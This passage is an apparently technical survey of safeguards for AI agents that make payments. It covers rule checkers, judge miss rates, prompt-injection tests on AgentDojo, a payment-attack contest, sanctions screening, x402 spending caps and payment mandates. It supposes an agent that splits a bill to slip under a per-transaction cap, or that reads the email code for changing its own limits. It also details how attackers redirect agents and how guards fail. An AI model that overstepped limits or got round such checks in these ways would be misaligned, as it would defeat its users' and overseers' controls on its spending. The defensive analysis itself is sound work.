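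*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls and tries to allow only those its task requires. A developer can write general rules, and a model can add others based on the user's request. For "pay the plumber", the model might permit one transfer and forbid everything else. Such rules could catch an agent that oversteps its task because they define what the task allows, but the model may have got that definition wrong.

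The model can also update the limits during the task, after reading what a tool returned. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical study that reviews Progent, warns that hostile material in those results may lead the model to loosen the limits. It also notes that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, and that Progent checks only tool calls, not harmful text in the agent's replies.

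A developer would also want to know whether a rule can ever fire, since a mistake in its condition could prevent this without anyone noticing. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Such rules can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether a rule can ever fire would require deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which is known to be impossible.

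If totals can only grow and each rule compares a total with a fixed number, a program can always fully check what the rules do, although it may take a long time. Caps, rate limits and revocation meet these conditions, and according to Ray, so do the common rules in Progent. A more powerful rule language may be a worse choice for a payment guard, because nobody can fully check what its rules do.

### How a judge's misses add up

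For the policy on personal data, the guard has to rely on a judge that sometimes misses a harmful call. Let its miss rate be *β*, and suppose that the agent proposes *H* harmful actions in one episode, meaning one run of a task. The judge stops any one of them with probability 1 − *β*. If its misses are independent, it stops all of them with probability (1 − *β*)^*H*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

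*R* = 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

A miss rate of 5% sounds low, but with 20 harmful proposals the risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Here *H* counts only harmful proposals, so the 64% risk applies to an agent that proposes 20 harmful actions, perhaps because an attacker has redirected it and it tries again after each block. If each call is instead harmful with probability *q*, independently of the others, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*, where *H* now counts all calls. With one harmful call in 1,000 and the same judge, the risk is 0.1% over 20 calls and 39% over 10,000.

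Independence is also doubtful, because a judge that misses one harmful email will probably miss a similar one. If its misses always occur together, the risk for the whole episode stays at 5%. If they never overlap, the risk can reach *Hβ*, which is 100% in this example. The union bound, a standard result in probability, covers every case:

*R* ≤ *Hβ*.

Keeping *β* below *δ*/*H* is therefore enough to keep the risk for the episode under a target *δ*, whatever the pattern of misses. For a 5% target and 20 harmful proposals, this means a miss rate of 0.25% per call, a twentieth of the original rate. If the misses were independent, 0.256% would be enough, so allowing for every pattern makes the limit only slightly stricter here.

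A builder can lower the miss rate by making the guard stricter. A judge typically gives each call a risk score, and the guard blocks any call that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful calls but also blocks more legitimate ones. Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that the information available to a guard sets a best possible trade-off between missing harmful calls and blocking legitimate ones. Combining several judges or changing their instructions can bring a guard closer to that limit, but only more information can improve the limit.

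### Scoring requests one at a time

Ray measured the trade-off by giving 23 judges 132 short texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents against prompt injection. Of these texts, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals an attacker might plant. The judges included small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, and most rated the risk of each text from 0 to 100.

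An ROC curve plots the share of harmful items a judge catches against the share of legitimate ones it blocks, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

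Bigger models were not consistently better, and none was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an area of .813. The sample was too small to show that they were equally good. Performance at the low false-block rates that a usable guard needs matters most to a builder, and it differed quite a lot among several judges with areas of about .81.

The judges received only the text. A request to send money to an account can read the same whether it comes from the user or from an attacker, and some of the planted goals contained no sign of where they came from. Whether judges can detect who gave an instruction is a separate test, which belongs with email screening. Results were much better with clearer material, and a judge with seven billion parameters had an area under the curve of .98 on 60 prepared tool calls.

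Next, Ray set a risk target for each judge and let a standard procedure, conformal calibration, choose the threshold. The procedure sorts the judge's scores for *n* known harmful examples from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate *τ*, it sets the threshold at the score in position

⌊(*n* + 1)*τ*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The guard then blocks everything that scores at least that much. If future harmful calls resemble the examples, the expected miss rate is at most *τ*.

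With a 5% target, all 23 judges had to block everything because there were too few calibration examples. Ray used half of the 35 harmful texts for calibration and the other half for testing, so *n* was at most 18. With 18 examples, the position is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. No score has position zero, so the procedure would block everything even with a perfect judge.

A 5% target needs at least 19 harmful examples. The 0.25% target from the previous calculation needs at least 399, all of them breaches of the policy in question and similar to the ones the guard will face. A company that has rarely leaked personal data may struggle to collect that many. Calibrating on whole recorded episodes avoids dividing the target by *H*, but the company then needs enough recorded episodes that resemble future ones.

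There were enough examples to set a threshold for a 10% target miss rate, but at that threshold Gemma blocked 78% of the legitimate texts while missing only 1% of the harmful ones. With a 20% target, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test could not confirm that it had met the target. On the 60 clearer tool calls, by contrast, the seven-billion-parameter judge averaged a 6% miss rate and a 3% false-block rate with a 10% target. The share of legitimate cases blocked at a given level of safety therefore depends heavily on how easy they are to tell from harmful ones.

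A product's label doesn't reliably show how well it will catch violations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations in the small prepared set and 46% of the harmful AgentDojo texts. Its false-block rate was about 10% in both. It was trained to recognise harmful content, and an email that sends a customer list to the wrong person may contain none.

Ray tested 11 judges with altered input, which raised the miss rate of 8 of them. This fits the earlier warning about relying on calibration against an attacker.

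### A judge inside a running agent

In a further experiment, Ray put judges in front of a working agent, a small open model. The agent carried out AgentDojo's tasks in banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and office work while exposed to prompt injections meant to redirect it. Each condition covered 949 episodes. The strict judge was a three-billion-parameter model with a low threshold, and the more lenient judge was a seven-billion-parameter model with a higher threshold.

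| Guard | Calls stopped | Successful attacks, of 949 | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lighter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict judge prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by stopping almost four calls in five. The lighter judge's effect was not statistically significant. Because the two judges differ in both model and threshold, the results don't show which of these caused the difference in performance.

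Some of the reduction would have happened without any judgement, since a guard that blocks calls at random also stops attacks. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that each attack depends on a single call and that the agent never retries. Random blocking at the lighter judge's rate in each set of tasks would then have left about 32 successful attacks, compared with the 30 that the judge left. At the strict judge's rates, random blocking would have left about 14, compared with the judge's 4. By this estimate, the strict judge did pick out attacks, but the lighter one did hardly better than chance.

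The drawback of relying on judgement is clearest on the office tasks. No attack succeeded there in 560 episodes without a guard, so a guard had nothing to prevent. The strict judge still stopped 85% of the calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. On the banking tasks, it stopped 91% of the calls, yet task success fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%.

These numbers come from a single-author preprint that tested a weak agent, which failed three-quarters of its tasks even without a guard. A stronger agent would complete more tasks and might also carry out more of the attackers' instructions. The experiment is better evidence of how a guard can affect an agent than of the rates to expect from a current product.

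Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, an effect that is missed when a judge scores texts one at a time. Ray reran 389 episodes from the three sets of tasks where attacks could succeed, with and without each guard. The strict judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. The lighter judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the same setup gave slightly different results each time.

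Ray also proves that recordings of an unguarded agent are not, in general, enough to predict how many false blocks a guard will make. Two agents can behave identically until they are blocked, after which one gives up and the other proposes a new harmful action. Their unguarded recordings are the same, but the second agent needs a guard that keeps blocking, which leads to more false blocks. To tell the two apart, someone has to run them with the guard switched on.

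A small invented model suggests that a guard should remember its own blocks. In the model, the agent gets a second attempt after a block. The second attempt's risk score is the same whatever the first score was, but the attempt is harmful 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. With the risk per episode held to 5%, a guard that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a guard that used only the current score and step and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

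### Open Agent Passport

The published figures for deterministic authorisation look much better than any of these. *Before the Tool Call* presents Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for checking each tool call against written rules. It reports that no attack succeeded under restrictive policies and that the median check took 53 milliseconds.

The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, for example payments of up to $5,000 each. When the agent proposes a call, the guard checks that the passport is active and covers this kind of action. It then finds the matching set of rules and refuses the call if any rule forbids it. It also refuses if the passport is invalid or the rules are missing. The rules can only compare numbers and look things up in lists, so every check is deterministic and finishes quickly. The specification lets the guard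 refer a call to a person, but the March 2026 version of the software could not yet do so.

The 53 milliseconds is the time spent on the provider's servers and excludes network time. Running the check on the user's machine took 174 milliseconds, mainly because each check started a separate program.

The attack results come from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making payments. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. That policy allowed payments to anyone, so most of the successful attacks were transfers that the rules permitted. Under the most restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. That policy gave the agent no permission to make payments and set its limit at $0, so no attack could succeed as long as the software worked. The contest shows that the guard applied its policy, but a business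 that has to pay suppliers could not use the most restrictive one.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a more informative test, with policies between these extremes. Uchibeke also wrote the earlier paper and founded the company that develops OAP, so the results call for caution, but the new test's data are public. The test replayed 4,371 messages from the contest to 14 models, with and without the check. One policy allowed payments of up to $2,500 to three approved recipients. The other two allowed only one recipient and had lower limits and a daily cap, and one of them also had an audit code.

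Under these three policies, the models made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs without the guard. With the guard, they made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs included a payment that went through. The guard refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it checked, and 148 of those refused were to recipients not on the list.

The guard compares each recipient with the list, and the test counts payments to recipients off the list, so zero is the only possible result if the code is right and every transfer passes through it. The test does provide evidence that the code was right over thousands of calls. It also shows that the models rarely failed without help, in about 0.18% of runs. Those failures came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and nearly half came from a single session. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments.

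The test does not show how often the guard blocks legitimate requests, because every message came from an attacker. A guard with an allowlist controls where the money can go, but it can still let through a payment that nobody owed. The models often paid the approved recipient when an attacker asked, and Uchibeke did not try to establish whether any of those payments were justified.

The daily cap is simple in Ray's theory, but it got very little testing. Only six transfer calls reached the guard under the policy with a daily cap and no audit code. The original specification checked each call separately, as AEGIS does, and *Before the Tool Call* says a later version should keep running totals. Until it does, a builder who needs a cap has to supply the total from elsewhere.

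*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a rival system, also points out that OAP checks the agent's passport but not who sent each message. If someone impersonates the user and requests a payment that the passport permits, the guard will allow it. The rival system therefore checks the sender's identity on every incoming message.

Exact rules also work only if every route to the action passes through the guard. He and Yu (2026) state this assumption explicitly for their cloud-system guard in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*. In their benchmark, written policies stopped 93% of unsafe requests, and a second check, which compared each request with the model's stated reason for it, stopped the remaining 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

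Even with every route covered, OAP cannot enforce the assistant's policy on personal data by itself. The sample passport has a field that forbids personal data, but another program must first decide whether an email contains any. If that program is a judge, the guard will let through personal data the judge misses and block emails the judge wrongly flags.

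## Screening who gets paid: wallet addresses, sanctions lists and links

An allowlist works well for an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but it is little use when the agent buys from sellers it has never dealt with. The guard then has to look for reasons to distrust a payee. These checks are easiest to follow for cryptocurrency, where the payee is an address, a long string of characters that carries no name.

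The agent-guards package includes a payment tool that its developer also offers separately as payment-guard-mcp. The tool gives a verdict on an address or a payment link. Socket's *payment-guard-mcp* page lists 329 downloads a week and one maintainer, so very few agents can be relying on it. It is still a useful example because the developer documents what it leaves out.

### From a name to a verdict

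Suppose Hill Plumbing accepts cryptocurrency and prints `hillplumbing.eth` on its bills. Names like this come from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a public register that links readable names to addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. To turn the name into an address, the guard first computes a hash of the name, then looks up in the register which program holds the record for that hash, and gets the address from that program. The harness should then pay this address without looking up the name again, because the name's owner can change the address it points to.

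The guard does not compare a name with similar ones. If a forged bill gave the name as `hi11plumbing.eth`, with two digits in place of letters, the guard would look up and check the forger's address. It also can't look up names whose records are kept off Ethereum's main chain, such as the Basenames used on Coinbase's Base network. It reports that these names do not resolve, even though an ordinary wallet can pay them, so a legitimate payment may be held up.

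Next, the guard checks the address against the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which groups addresses by currency rather than by blockchain. Ethereum and the blockchains compatible with it share one address format, and the same key usually controls the same address on all of them. The guard therefore combines the six currency lists that use this format and applies a match on any of them to every compatible blockchain.

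It does not accept Bitcoin, Tron, Solana or Monero addresses, although OFAC lists some of those too. "Not sanctioned" therefore means only that the address is not on the six lists, and every response includes a statement of this coverage. If the sanctions list fails to load, the result is "unknown".

The guard also checks the address against public lists of reported scam addresses. Then it reads the blockchain to see whether the address is new or unused, and whether it belongs to a contract, which is a program that handles payments according to rules in its code.

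These last signals are weak because many honest payees also have new addresses. Suppose one payee in 1,000 is a scammer, and 80% of scammers' addresses are new, compared with 10% of honest payees' addresses. Then only about 0.8% of the payees with new addresses would be scammers. A new address may justify a second look at a large payment, but a guard that blocked every new address would mostly block payments to honest payees.

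The verdict is "safe", "caution" or "block". When the agent wants to buy a token, the guard can also simulate buying and selling it to check whether a buyer could get the money back out. The simulation works only on Ethereum and Base, so the guard sensibly gives every token on the other three supported networks at least a "caution".

By default, the package sends its queries to the developer's server. A company that treats its suppliers as confidential can use its own server instead.

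### What the sanctions list covers

In 2018, OFAC began including cryptocurrency addresses among the identifying details of people and firms on its main sanctions list. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, each with 16 possible values, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible addresses. A guard that checks for exact matches will therefore practically never mistake an honest payee's address for a listed one.

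For names, however, OFAC's guidance for the virtual-currency industry recommends approximate matching, so that a payment to "Krajinvestbank" still brings up the listed "Krayinvestbank". This catches misspellings, but it also flags innocent people whose names resemble a listed one.

Exact matching avoids that problem but misses more, because a listed person can use other addresses. OFAC says in *Questions on Virtual Currency* that its address listings are "not likely to be exhaustive". The legal duty is the same as for ordinary money and concerns the listed person, whichever address they use.

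The duty also covers firms that aren't on any list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, sanctions apply to any entity in which listed persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, US persons may not deal with it. An address check can't detect such a company without data on who owns it and which addresses it uses.

Paying such a company by accident can still be a violation. OFAC generally applies strict liability, so it can often fine a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that a payment broke the rules, and a "safe" verdict is not a defence in itself. However, OFAC considers the circumstances, and may give the payer credit for a screening programme suited to the payer's risks.

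OFAC also expects companies to use the information they have. Its guidance describes a payment company that reached a settlement in 2021 after screening its merchants but not the people who bought from them. The company had received some buyers' names and addresses, and sometimes their IP addresses. An agent's harness is often in a similar position, since it may hold an invoice with a firm's name and country. A guard that receives only the wallet address can't check the name or country against a sanctions list.

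OFAC suggests that companies consider software that traces links between unlisted addresses and listed ones, such as a shared wallet or past dealings. This tracing is possible because blockchain transactions are public.

But tracing soon implicates a lot of people. If every address has dealt with 20 others, up to 20³, or 8,000, addresses lie exactly three steps from a single listed one. Most of their owners may not know about the connection. A guard that blocks payments over indirect links needs another test, such as how much of the money came from the listed address.

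### Screening inside the wallet

The sanctions lookup in agent-guards runs only if the model calls it. A wallet provider can do better by running the check on every transfer, as Coinbase and Circle both say they do in wallets made for agents.

Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, keeps its wallet's private keys on its own systems, so an agent can request a transfer but can't sign one. Coinbase screens all transfers against OFAC's lists and blocks any that match before they reach the blockchain. Coinbase says the wallet also works on Solana, whose addresses payment-guard-mcp would refuse to check.

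Coinbase also says it automatically blocks "high-risk interactions", but its overview of the wallet doesn't define high risk or give error rates. Coinbase has a separate service for screening addresses, which Persona, an identity verification company, offers to its own customers. According to Persona's *Coinbase integration overview*, this service rates an address as low, medium or high risk and may give reasons, such as a link to a darknet market. Persona doesn't connect the service with the agent wallet, so the wallet may use different criteria.

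Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, splits each wallet's key into two shares, and a transfer needs both. This stops Circle from moving the money without the user's authorisation, and presumably stops the agent from moving it without Circle. Circle screens all transfers for sanctions before they reach the blockchain, and users can add their own allowlists and blocklists.

When Circle detects a sanctioned address, it denies the transaction and stops the wallet from sending any money until it has reviewed the case. This applies whether the wallet is sending money to the sanctioned address or receiving money from it. A wallet's owner generally can't refuse an incoming transfer, so an unwanted payment from a sanctioned address could delay an agent's legitimate payments. Although Circle does the screening, the developer remains responsible for making sure its wallets don't transact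 with sanctioned addresses.

Circle offers approved customers more detailed screening, which its *Integrated Compliance Management* page labels a beta version. A customer builds rules from three criteria: the category of risk, how closely the address is connected to it (through ownership, direct dealings or an indirect link), and a score from low to severe.

Circle supports 38 combinations of these criteria, but only three are active by default on live networks. These three cover addresses whose owners have a severe score for sanctions, terrorist financing or child sexual abuse material. "Illicit behaviour", the category most likely to include ordinary scams, is off until the customer adds a rule for it. Circle says the defaults may not be enough. A company that keeps them may have good protection against paying sanctioned groups but little protection against paying scammers.

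Customers can also check an address without making a transfer. Circle returns "APPROVED" or "DENIED", along with findings from the outside firms that supply its data. Circle doesn't describe a result equivalent to "unknown", so a developer should ask what happens when one of those firms is unavailable. A denial can come with a recommendation to deny the transaction, review the wallet or freeze it. Circle's setup guide shows that the customer still has to act on the recommendation in this mode.

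For money held in their own wallets, Coinbase's and Circle's checks have much better coverage than the small package. They don't screen payments an agent makes from a wallet elsewhere. The package is better documented, so anyone can work out which addresses it leaves unchecked.

### Checking a payment link

Agents often start with a link instead of a wallet address. A bill may contain a link, or a website may charge through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services without a person completing the checkout. payment-guard-mcp checks the link's URL and where it leads.

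One check flags links that contain a well-known brand name outside the registered domain. Whoever registers a domain such as `secure-pay.xyz` can put almost any text in front of it. In `paypal.com.secure-pay.xyz`, the owner of `secure-pay.xyz` has added the part that resembles PayPal's address.

This rule covers 14 brands and matches only exact spellings, so it misses `paypa1.com`, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. It may also flag legitimate sites, apparently including a checkout page that Hill Plumbing named `paypal.hillplumbing.com`, if it had one.

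Other checks flag recently registered domains, domain endings with a history of abuse, link-shortening services and an encoding that allows foreign letters in web addresses. Scammers often use new domains because their old ones get reported, but honest businesses register new domains too. As with a new wallet address, a new domain is better suited to a warning than to an automatic block.

A link can also forward the visitor to another site, so the guard follows it and checks only the final destination against its rules, not any sites in between. This is usually the right choice for a payment, since the payment request appears on the final page.

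OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for a different danger, that of leaking private data through links. Opening a link sends the full web address to the site. If an attacker gets an agent to add a user's private details to an address and open it, the site's owner can read them in the server's records. This may happen in the background, for instance while the agent loads an image.

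OpenAI says a list of trusted sites does not solve this, partly because trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people might click through them without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact web address is already public. It keeps an index of addresses found by a crawler, a program that scans public pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. If not, the system either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

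The reasoning is that an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If an agent would send something it learned in the conversation to an outside party, OpenAI says the system either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Seeing the actual data gives the user something more concrete to judge than a general warning would.

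This check does little to help an agent decide whom to pay. A scam shop that has been online for a month may well be in the index, while a genuine payment link with its own invoice number probably won't be. The agent could then open the scam page automatically but have to ask before opening the genuine one. OpenAI says explicitly that the check does not establish that a page's content is trustworthy. An agent that pays through links needs a separate check on the payee.

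### A clean address that belongs to the wrong payee

A list contains only addresses that somebody has already reported or identified. If a scam address receives payments at a steady rate for *L* days and reaches the list after *d* days, the share of payments that the list could stop is at most

1 − *d*/*L*,

or nothing if *d* is greater than *L*. With a life of ten days and a delay of four, that is 60%. If the scammer gives up the address after one day, the list stops none of the payments. In the theft of DRB tokens through Grok and Bankr's bot, screening against lists would have helped only if the attacker's wallet was already on one.

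The forged plumber's bill is even harder to catch. The forger's address may be months old and have no complaints against it, in which case it passes every list check. These checks can also miss an honest mistake, such as when the agent confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one, a respectable business that no list should contain.

Banks in the UK and the euro area have a check aimed at this problem, called confirmation of payee or verification of payee. Before a transfer, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the account. If the agent enters "Hill Plumbing" with the forger's account number, the receiving bank should reply that they do not match. The check has limits, since a business may trade under a different name from the one on its account, and a fraudster may open an account in a similar name.

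Public blockchains have no direct equivalent because no bank records the owner's name beside an address. An ENS name can't substitute for such a record, because anyone can register an unused one without proving who they are.

A guard can instead use the payer's own records. If the plumber has been paid at the same address six times and a new bill gives a different one, the change is a reason to ask. The guard can also flag an address that came from an email or a web page. 402Sentinel, another small package that Socket lists, is advertised as comparing the payee with the address the user normally pays and checking whether the address appeared in untrusted text, for $0.002 a call.

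This would catch the forged bill without any list, but only if the user has paid the supplier before. A first payment has no earlier details to compare with, and most new payees' details come from a website or an email. Genuine suppliers also change their accounts, so the user has to confirm new details another way, such as by calling the phone number on an old bill, because the forger may have supplied the number on the new one.

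The developers of these tools have published few figures on how well they work. The 80% catch rate for agent-guards doesn't measure how well it screens payees, because the test cases listed on Glama cover injected instructions, hidden text, emails, commands, passwords and package names, but no payments.

To measure realistically how often a guard misses scam addresses, a researcher needs the lists it checks as they stood on the day of each payment. Many known scam addresses were probably not yet listed when the victims paid, so a test using today's lists would understate the miss rate. To measure false blocks, the researcher also needs a sample of ordinary payees, including plenty with new addresses and new websites.

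## Limiting what is paid: spending caps and signed authorisations

A guard that can't detect whether a payee is honest can still limit how much the agent pays. It can cap spending per payment or per period. Alternatively, the user can sign a statement of what the agent may buy, and the payment system can reject anything else. Either limit has to apply before the agent commits to a payment, which in the x402 payment protocol happens when the agent signs, before any money moves.

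### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent wants a credit report on Hill Plumbing from a website that charges 0.05 USDC, or five cents. x402's *Facilitator* page divides the exchange into 12 steps, which fall into four stages.

The agent first requests the report, as a browser would. The server returns the status code 402, "Payment Required", with its terms, including the price and the address to pay.

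Next, the agent's software chooses one of the payment options on offer, signs a payment and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.

The server then uses a facilitator, a service that interacts with the blockchain on its behalf. The facilitator verifies that the signed payment matches the terms, and the server compiles the report. The server requests settlement only after both steps are complete. To settle the payment, the facilitator submits it to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.

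Finally, the server delivers the report with a confirmation of the payment. Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives the same order, with the work done between verification and settlement. If settlement fails, the server has done the work without being paid, but it can still withhold the result.

The facilitator never holds the money. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the message that the agent usually signs on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. It has six fields: the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the payment is valid, and a number that works only once. The token contract, which is the program that keeps everyone's USDC balances, needs nothing more from the agent to move the money, as long as the signature is valid, the current time is between those two limits and the number is unused.

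A guard has to act before the agent signs, because the payer can cancel a signed payment only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment does. A guard that enforces a daily cap should also count each payment toward the cap when the agent signs it. If the guard waited for settlement, the agent could meanwhile sign several payments that together exceed the cap.

The fixed price in this example is what x402's *Payment Schemes* page calls the `exact` scheme. Under the `upto` scheme, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual usage. A guard should count the whole maximum towards the spending cap, because the seller determines how much of it to take.

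One of x402's stated principles is that neither the server nor the facilitator may move funds except as the client intended. However, the specification leaves the client's budget out of scope, so an agent can follow the protocol and still empty its wallet through a series of correctly signed payments.

### Four checks before the signature

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) presents presidio-hardened-x402, an open-source Python package from April 2026 that adds a budget and three other controls. It wraps the standard x402 client, so developers can install it without changing the agent's own code. It runs after the server sends its price and before the agent signs the payment.

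The first control removes personal data. A payment request also carries the resource's web address, a description and a reason, and any of these can identify someone, as when an address ends in `/records/john-smith/summary`. Both the server and the facilitator receive this text, usually without the data processing agreement that Stantchev says European privacy law requires. The wrapper replaces any personal data it finds with a placeholder such as `<PERSON>`, and it blocks the payment if the filter crashes.

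This protects the user only partly. The agent had to request the web address to learn the price, so the server already has it. The filter can keep names in addresses only from the facilitator.

The second control caps single payments, the total paid over any 24 hours, and payments to any one site. The cap on single payments directly defends against a server that quotes an inflated price.

The third control refuses repeated payments. The wrapper computes a fingerprint of each payment and refuses any that matches a recent one. Stantchev's reason is that someone who intercepts a signed payment could submit it again and charge the agent twice. The signed message described above should prevent this, because the token contract accepts each one-time number only once. When You and colleagues tried to take a second payment with the same signature, every attempt failed.

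The control could still catch an agent that is stuck in a loop and signs a new payment for the same thing, provided the fingerprint leaves out the one-time number. But legitimate payments can look alike too. In 20-second samples of payments on the Base network, You et al. found that 40.1% closely matched another payment, with the same payer, payee and amount and an overlapping period of validity. An agent that buys 50 share prices from one site may make 50 such payments. The fingerprint therefore has to include what the agent is buying, or the guard will block many legitimate payments.

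If several copies of an agent run at once, they need a shared store of fingerprints. When that store stops responding, each copy falls back on its own memory, so it can't detect that another copy has already paid. Stantchev still counts this as failing safe.

The fourth control logs every decision, including the decision to allow a payment, in a tamper-evident chain like the one in AEGIS.

Stantchev tested only the filter. He generated 2,000 payment records from templates, 722 of them with personal data, and ran the filter on them in 42 configurations. Seven used patterns alone, one for each of six types of data and one for all six together. The other 35 added a language model that recognises names from context, and covered the same seven choices of data at each of five confidence thresholds.

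The recommended configuration had a precision of .972, meaning that 97.2% of the items it flagged really were personal data. Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, was .898. Recall is the share of the personal data that the filter caught, and it follows from the other two:

*R* = *F*1 × *P* / (2*P* − *F*1) = .898 × .972 / (1.944 − .898) ≈ .834.

Stantchev's own results table also gives .834, so the filter missed about one item in six. The misses were far from evenly spread.

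| Type of data | Items in the test | Share caught | Items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 321 | 55.1% | 144 |
| Email addresses | 313 | 100% | 0 |
| Bank account numbers | 96 | 100% | 0 |
| US social security numbers | 85 | 100% | 0 |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 96.9% | 1 |
| Card numbers | 28 | 100% | 0 |
| All | 875 | 83.4% | 145 |

All but one of the 145 misses were names. A model that recognises names relies on capital letters and the surrounding sentence, and `john-smith` in a web address has neither. The overall miss rate therefore depends mostly on how often names appear. If names were the only personal data in the traffic, the filter would miss nearly half of them.

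Even these figures are rough. The 321 names appeared in only 11 written forms, of which the filter reliably caught about five, so the test is closer to 11 cases than 321. All the text was in English. Stantchev also writes that each of the 722 records received exactly one item, which doesn't fit a total of 875.

False alarms matter less here than in most guards, because the filter would have replaced the flagged word and let the payment continue. All 21 false alarms were harmless words mistaken for names. Speed is not an obstacle either, since the 99th-percentile delay was 5.73 milliseconds, although that figure depends on the slowest two or three of only 200 timed calls.

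### How much a capped agent can lose

The wrapper's caps apply only to payments that go through the wrapper. A wallet provider can cap everything the agent sends from its wallet. Circle, for example, lets users set four limits on the USDC and EURC (its euro equivalent) that an agent moves. According to Circle's *agent wallets* page, these limits also cover x402 payments. The example in Circle's instructions sets them at 100 per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. A wallet without custom limits can move only 100 USDC a month.

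According to Circle's *command reference*, the periods are rolling, so the daily limit applies to any 24-hour period instead of a calendar day. If a daily limit of 500 reset at midnight, an agent could spend 500 at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later.

The table covers a case in which an attacker takes control of an agent with the example limits and uses the whole allowance. The agent makes no payments of its own, and a day means 24 hours.

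| Period | Most the agent can lose | Earliest time it can lose that much |
|---|---|---|
| One transaction | 100 | The first payment |
| Any day | 500 | The fifth payment, perhaps within a minute |
| Any week | 2,000 | Three days after the first payment |
| Any month | 5,000 | 15 days after the first payment |

The attacker reaches the monthly figure by first taking 500 on each of days 1 to 4, which uses up the weekly limit. The first of those payments leaves the weekly window on day 8, so the attacker can take another 2,000 over days 8 to 11, then the last 1,000 on days 15 and 16.

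More generally, if *T* days pass before somebody stops the agent, and a month has 30 days, the loss is at most

min(500⌈*T*⌉, 2,000⌈*T*/7⌉, 5,000⌈*T*/30⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A user who notices within three days loses at most 1,500, and one who notices after two weeks loses at most 4,000. Over a year without anyone noticing, the total could pass 60,000. A cap therefore limits the loss only in combination with somebody checking the account.

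The figures also assume one wallet with limits that apply on every blockchain it uses. Circle allows each user up to five agent wallets. An agent with access to five funded wallets, each with these limits, could lose 25,000 in a month.

A cap does not ensure that money goes to the right payee. The forged and genuine plumber's bills are both for 240, so Circle would refuse both under the limit of 100 per transaction. If the user raised the limit to 250 to pay the plumber, the forged bill would also go through. Or the agent, trying to be helpful, might split the bill into payments of 100, 100 and 40, all of which the original limits allow.

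Caps are better at stopping large mistakes. If the agent misread 240 as 2,400, either version of the limit would stop the payment. This works only if the limit is close to what the agent normally spends. Half of the x402 payments for which You and colleagues could read the amount were for $0.0055 or less, and 99% were below a dollar. An agent buying only such services would need about 91,000 payments of the median size to reach a daily limit of 500. For this agent, a limit of one dollar per transaction would interrupt very few payments and catch an inflated price almost at once.

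Some money can also leave without passing Circle's check. On Ethereum-compatible blockchains, a wallet can grant another party an allowance, which lets that party withdraw tokens later. Circle counts a new allowance in full towards the limits when the agent grants it. But an allowance granted before the user sets a limit stays in force, and its holder can draw on it outside Circle. Tokens other than USDC and EURC don't count towards the limits, and the limits don't apply to a wallet that the user imports from a private key and keeps on the local machine.

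Changing a limit requires a code that Circle sends by email. An agent that manages the user's email might be able to read the code, so the user should have it sent to a mailbox the agent can't open.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A spending cap limits how much an agent spends but not what it buys. A mandate can limit both, because it is a signed statement of what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. A guard needs this description of the task to detect when the agent oversteps it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses three mandates for each purchase, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes each one.

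The user signs the intent mandate, which records what they want, such as running shoes of a certain model and size. The agent then searches merchants' offers and puts together a cart, and the chosen merchant signs a cart mandate that lists its contents. Finally, the user's wallet authorises a particular payment method for that cart through the payment mandate. An auditor can follow the three mandates from the request to the charge.

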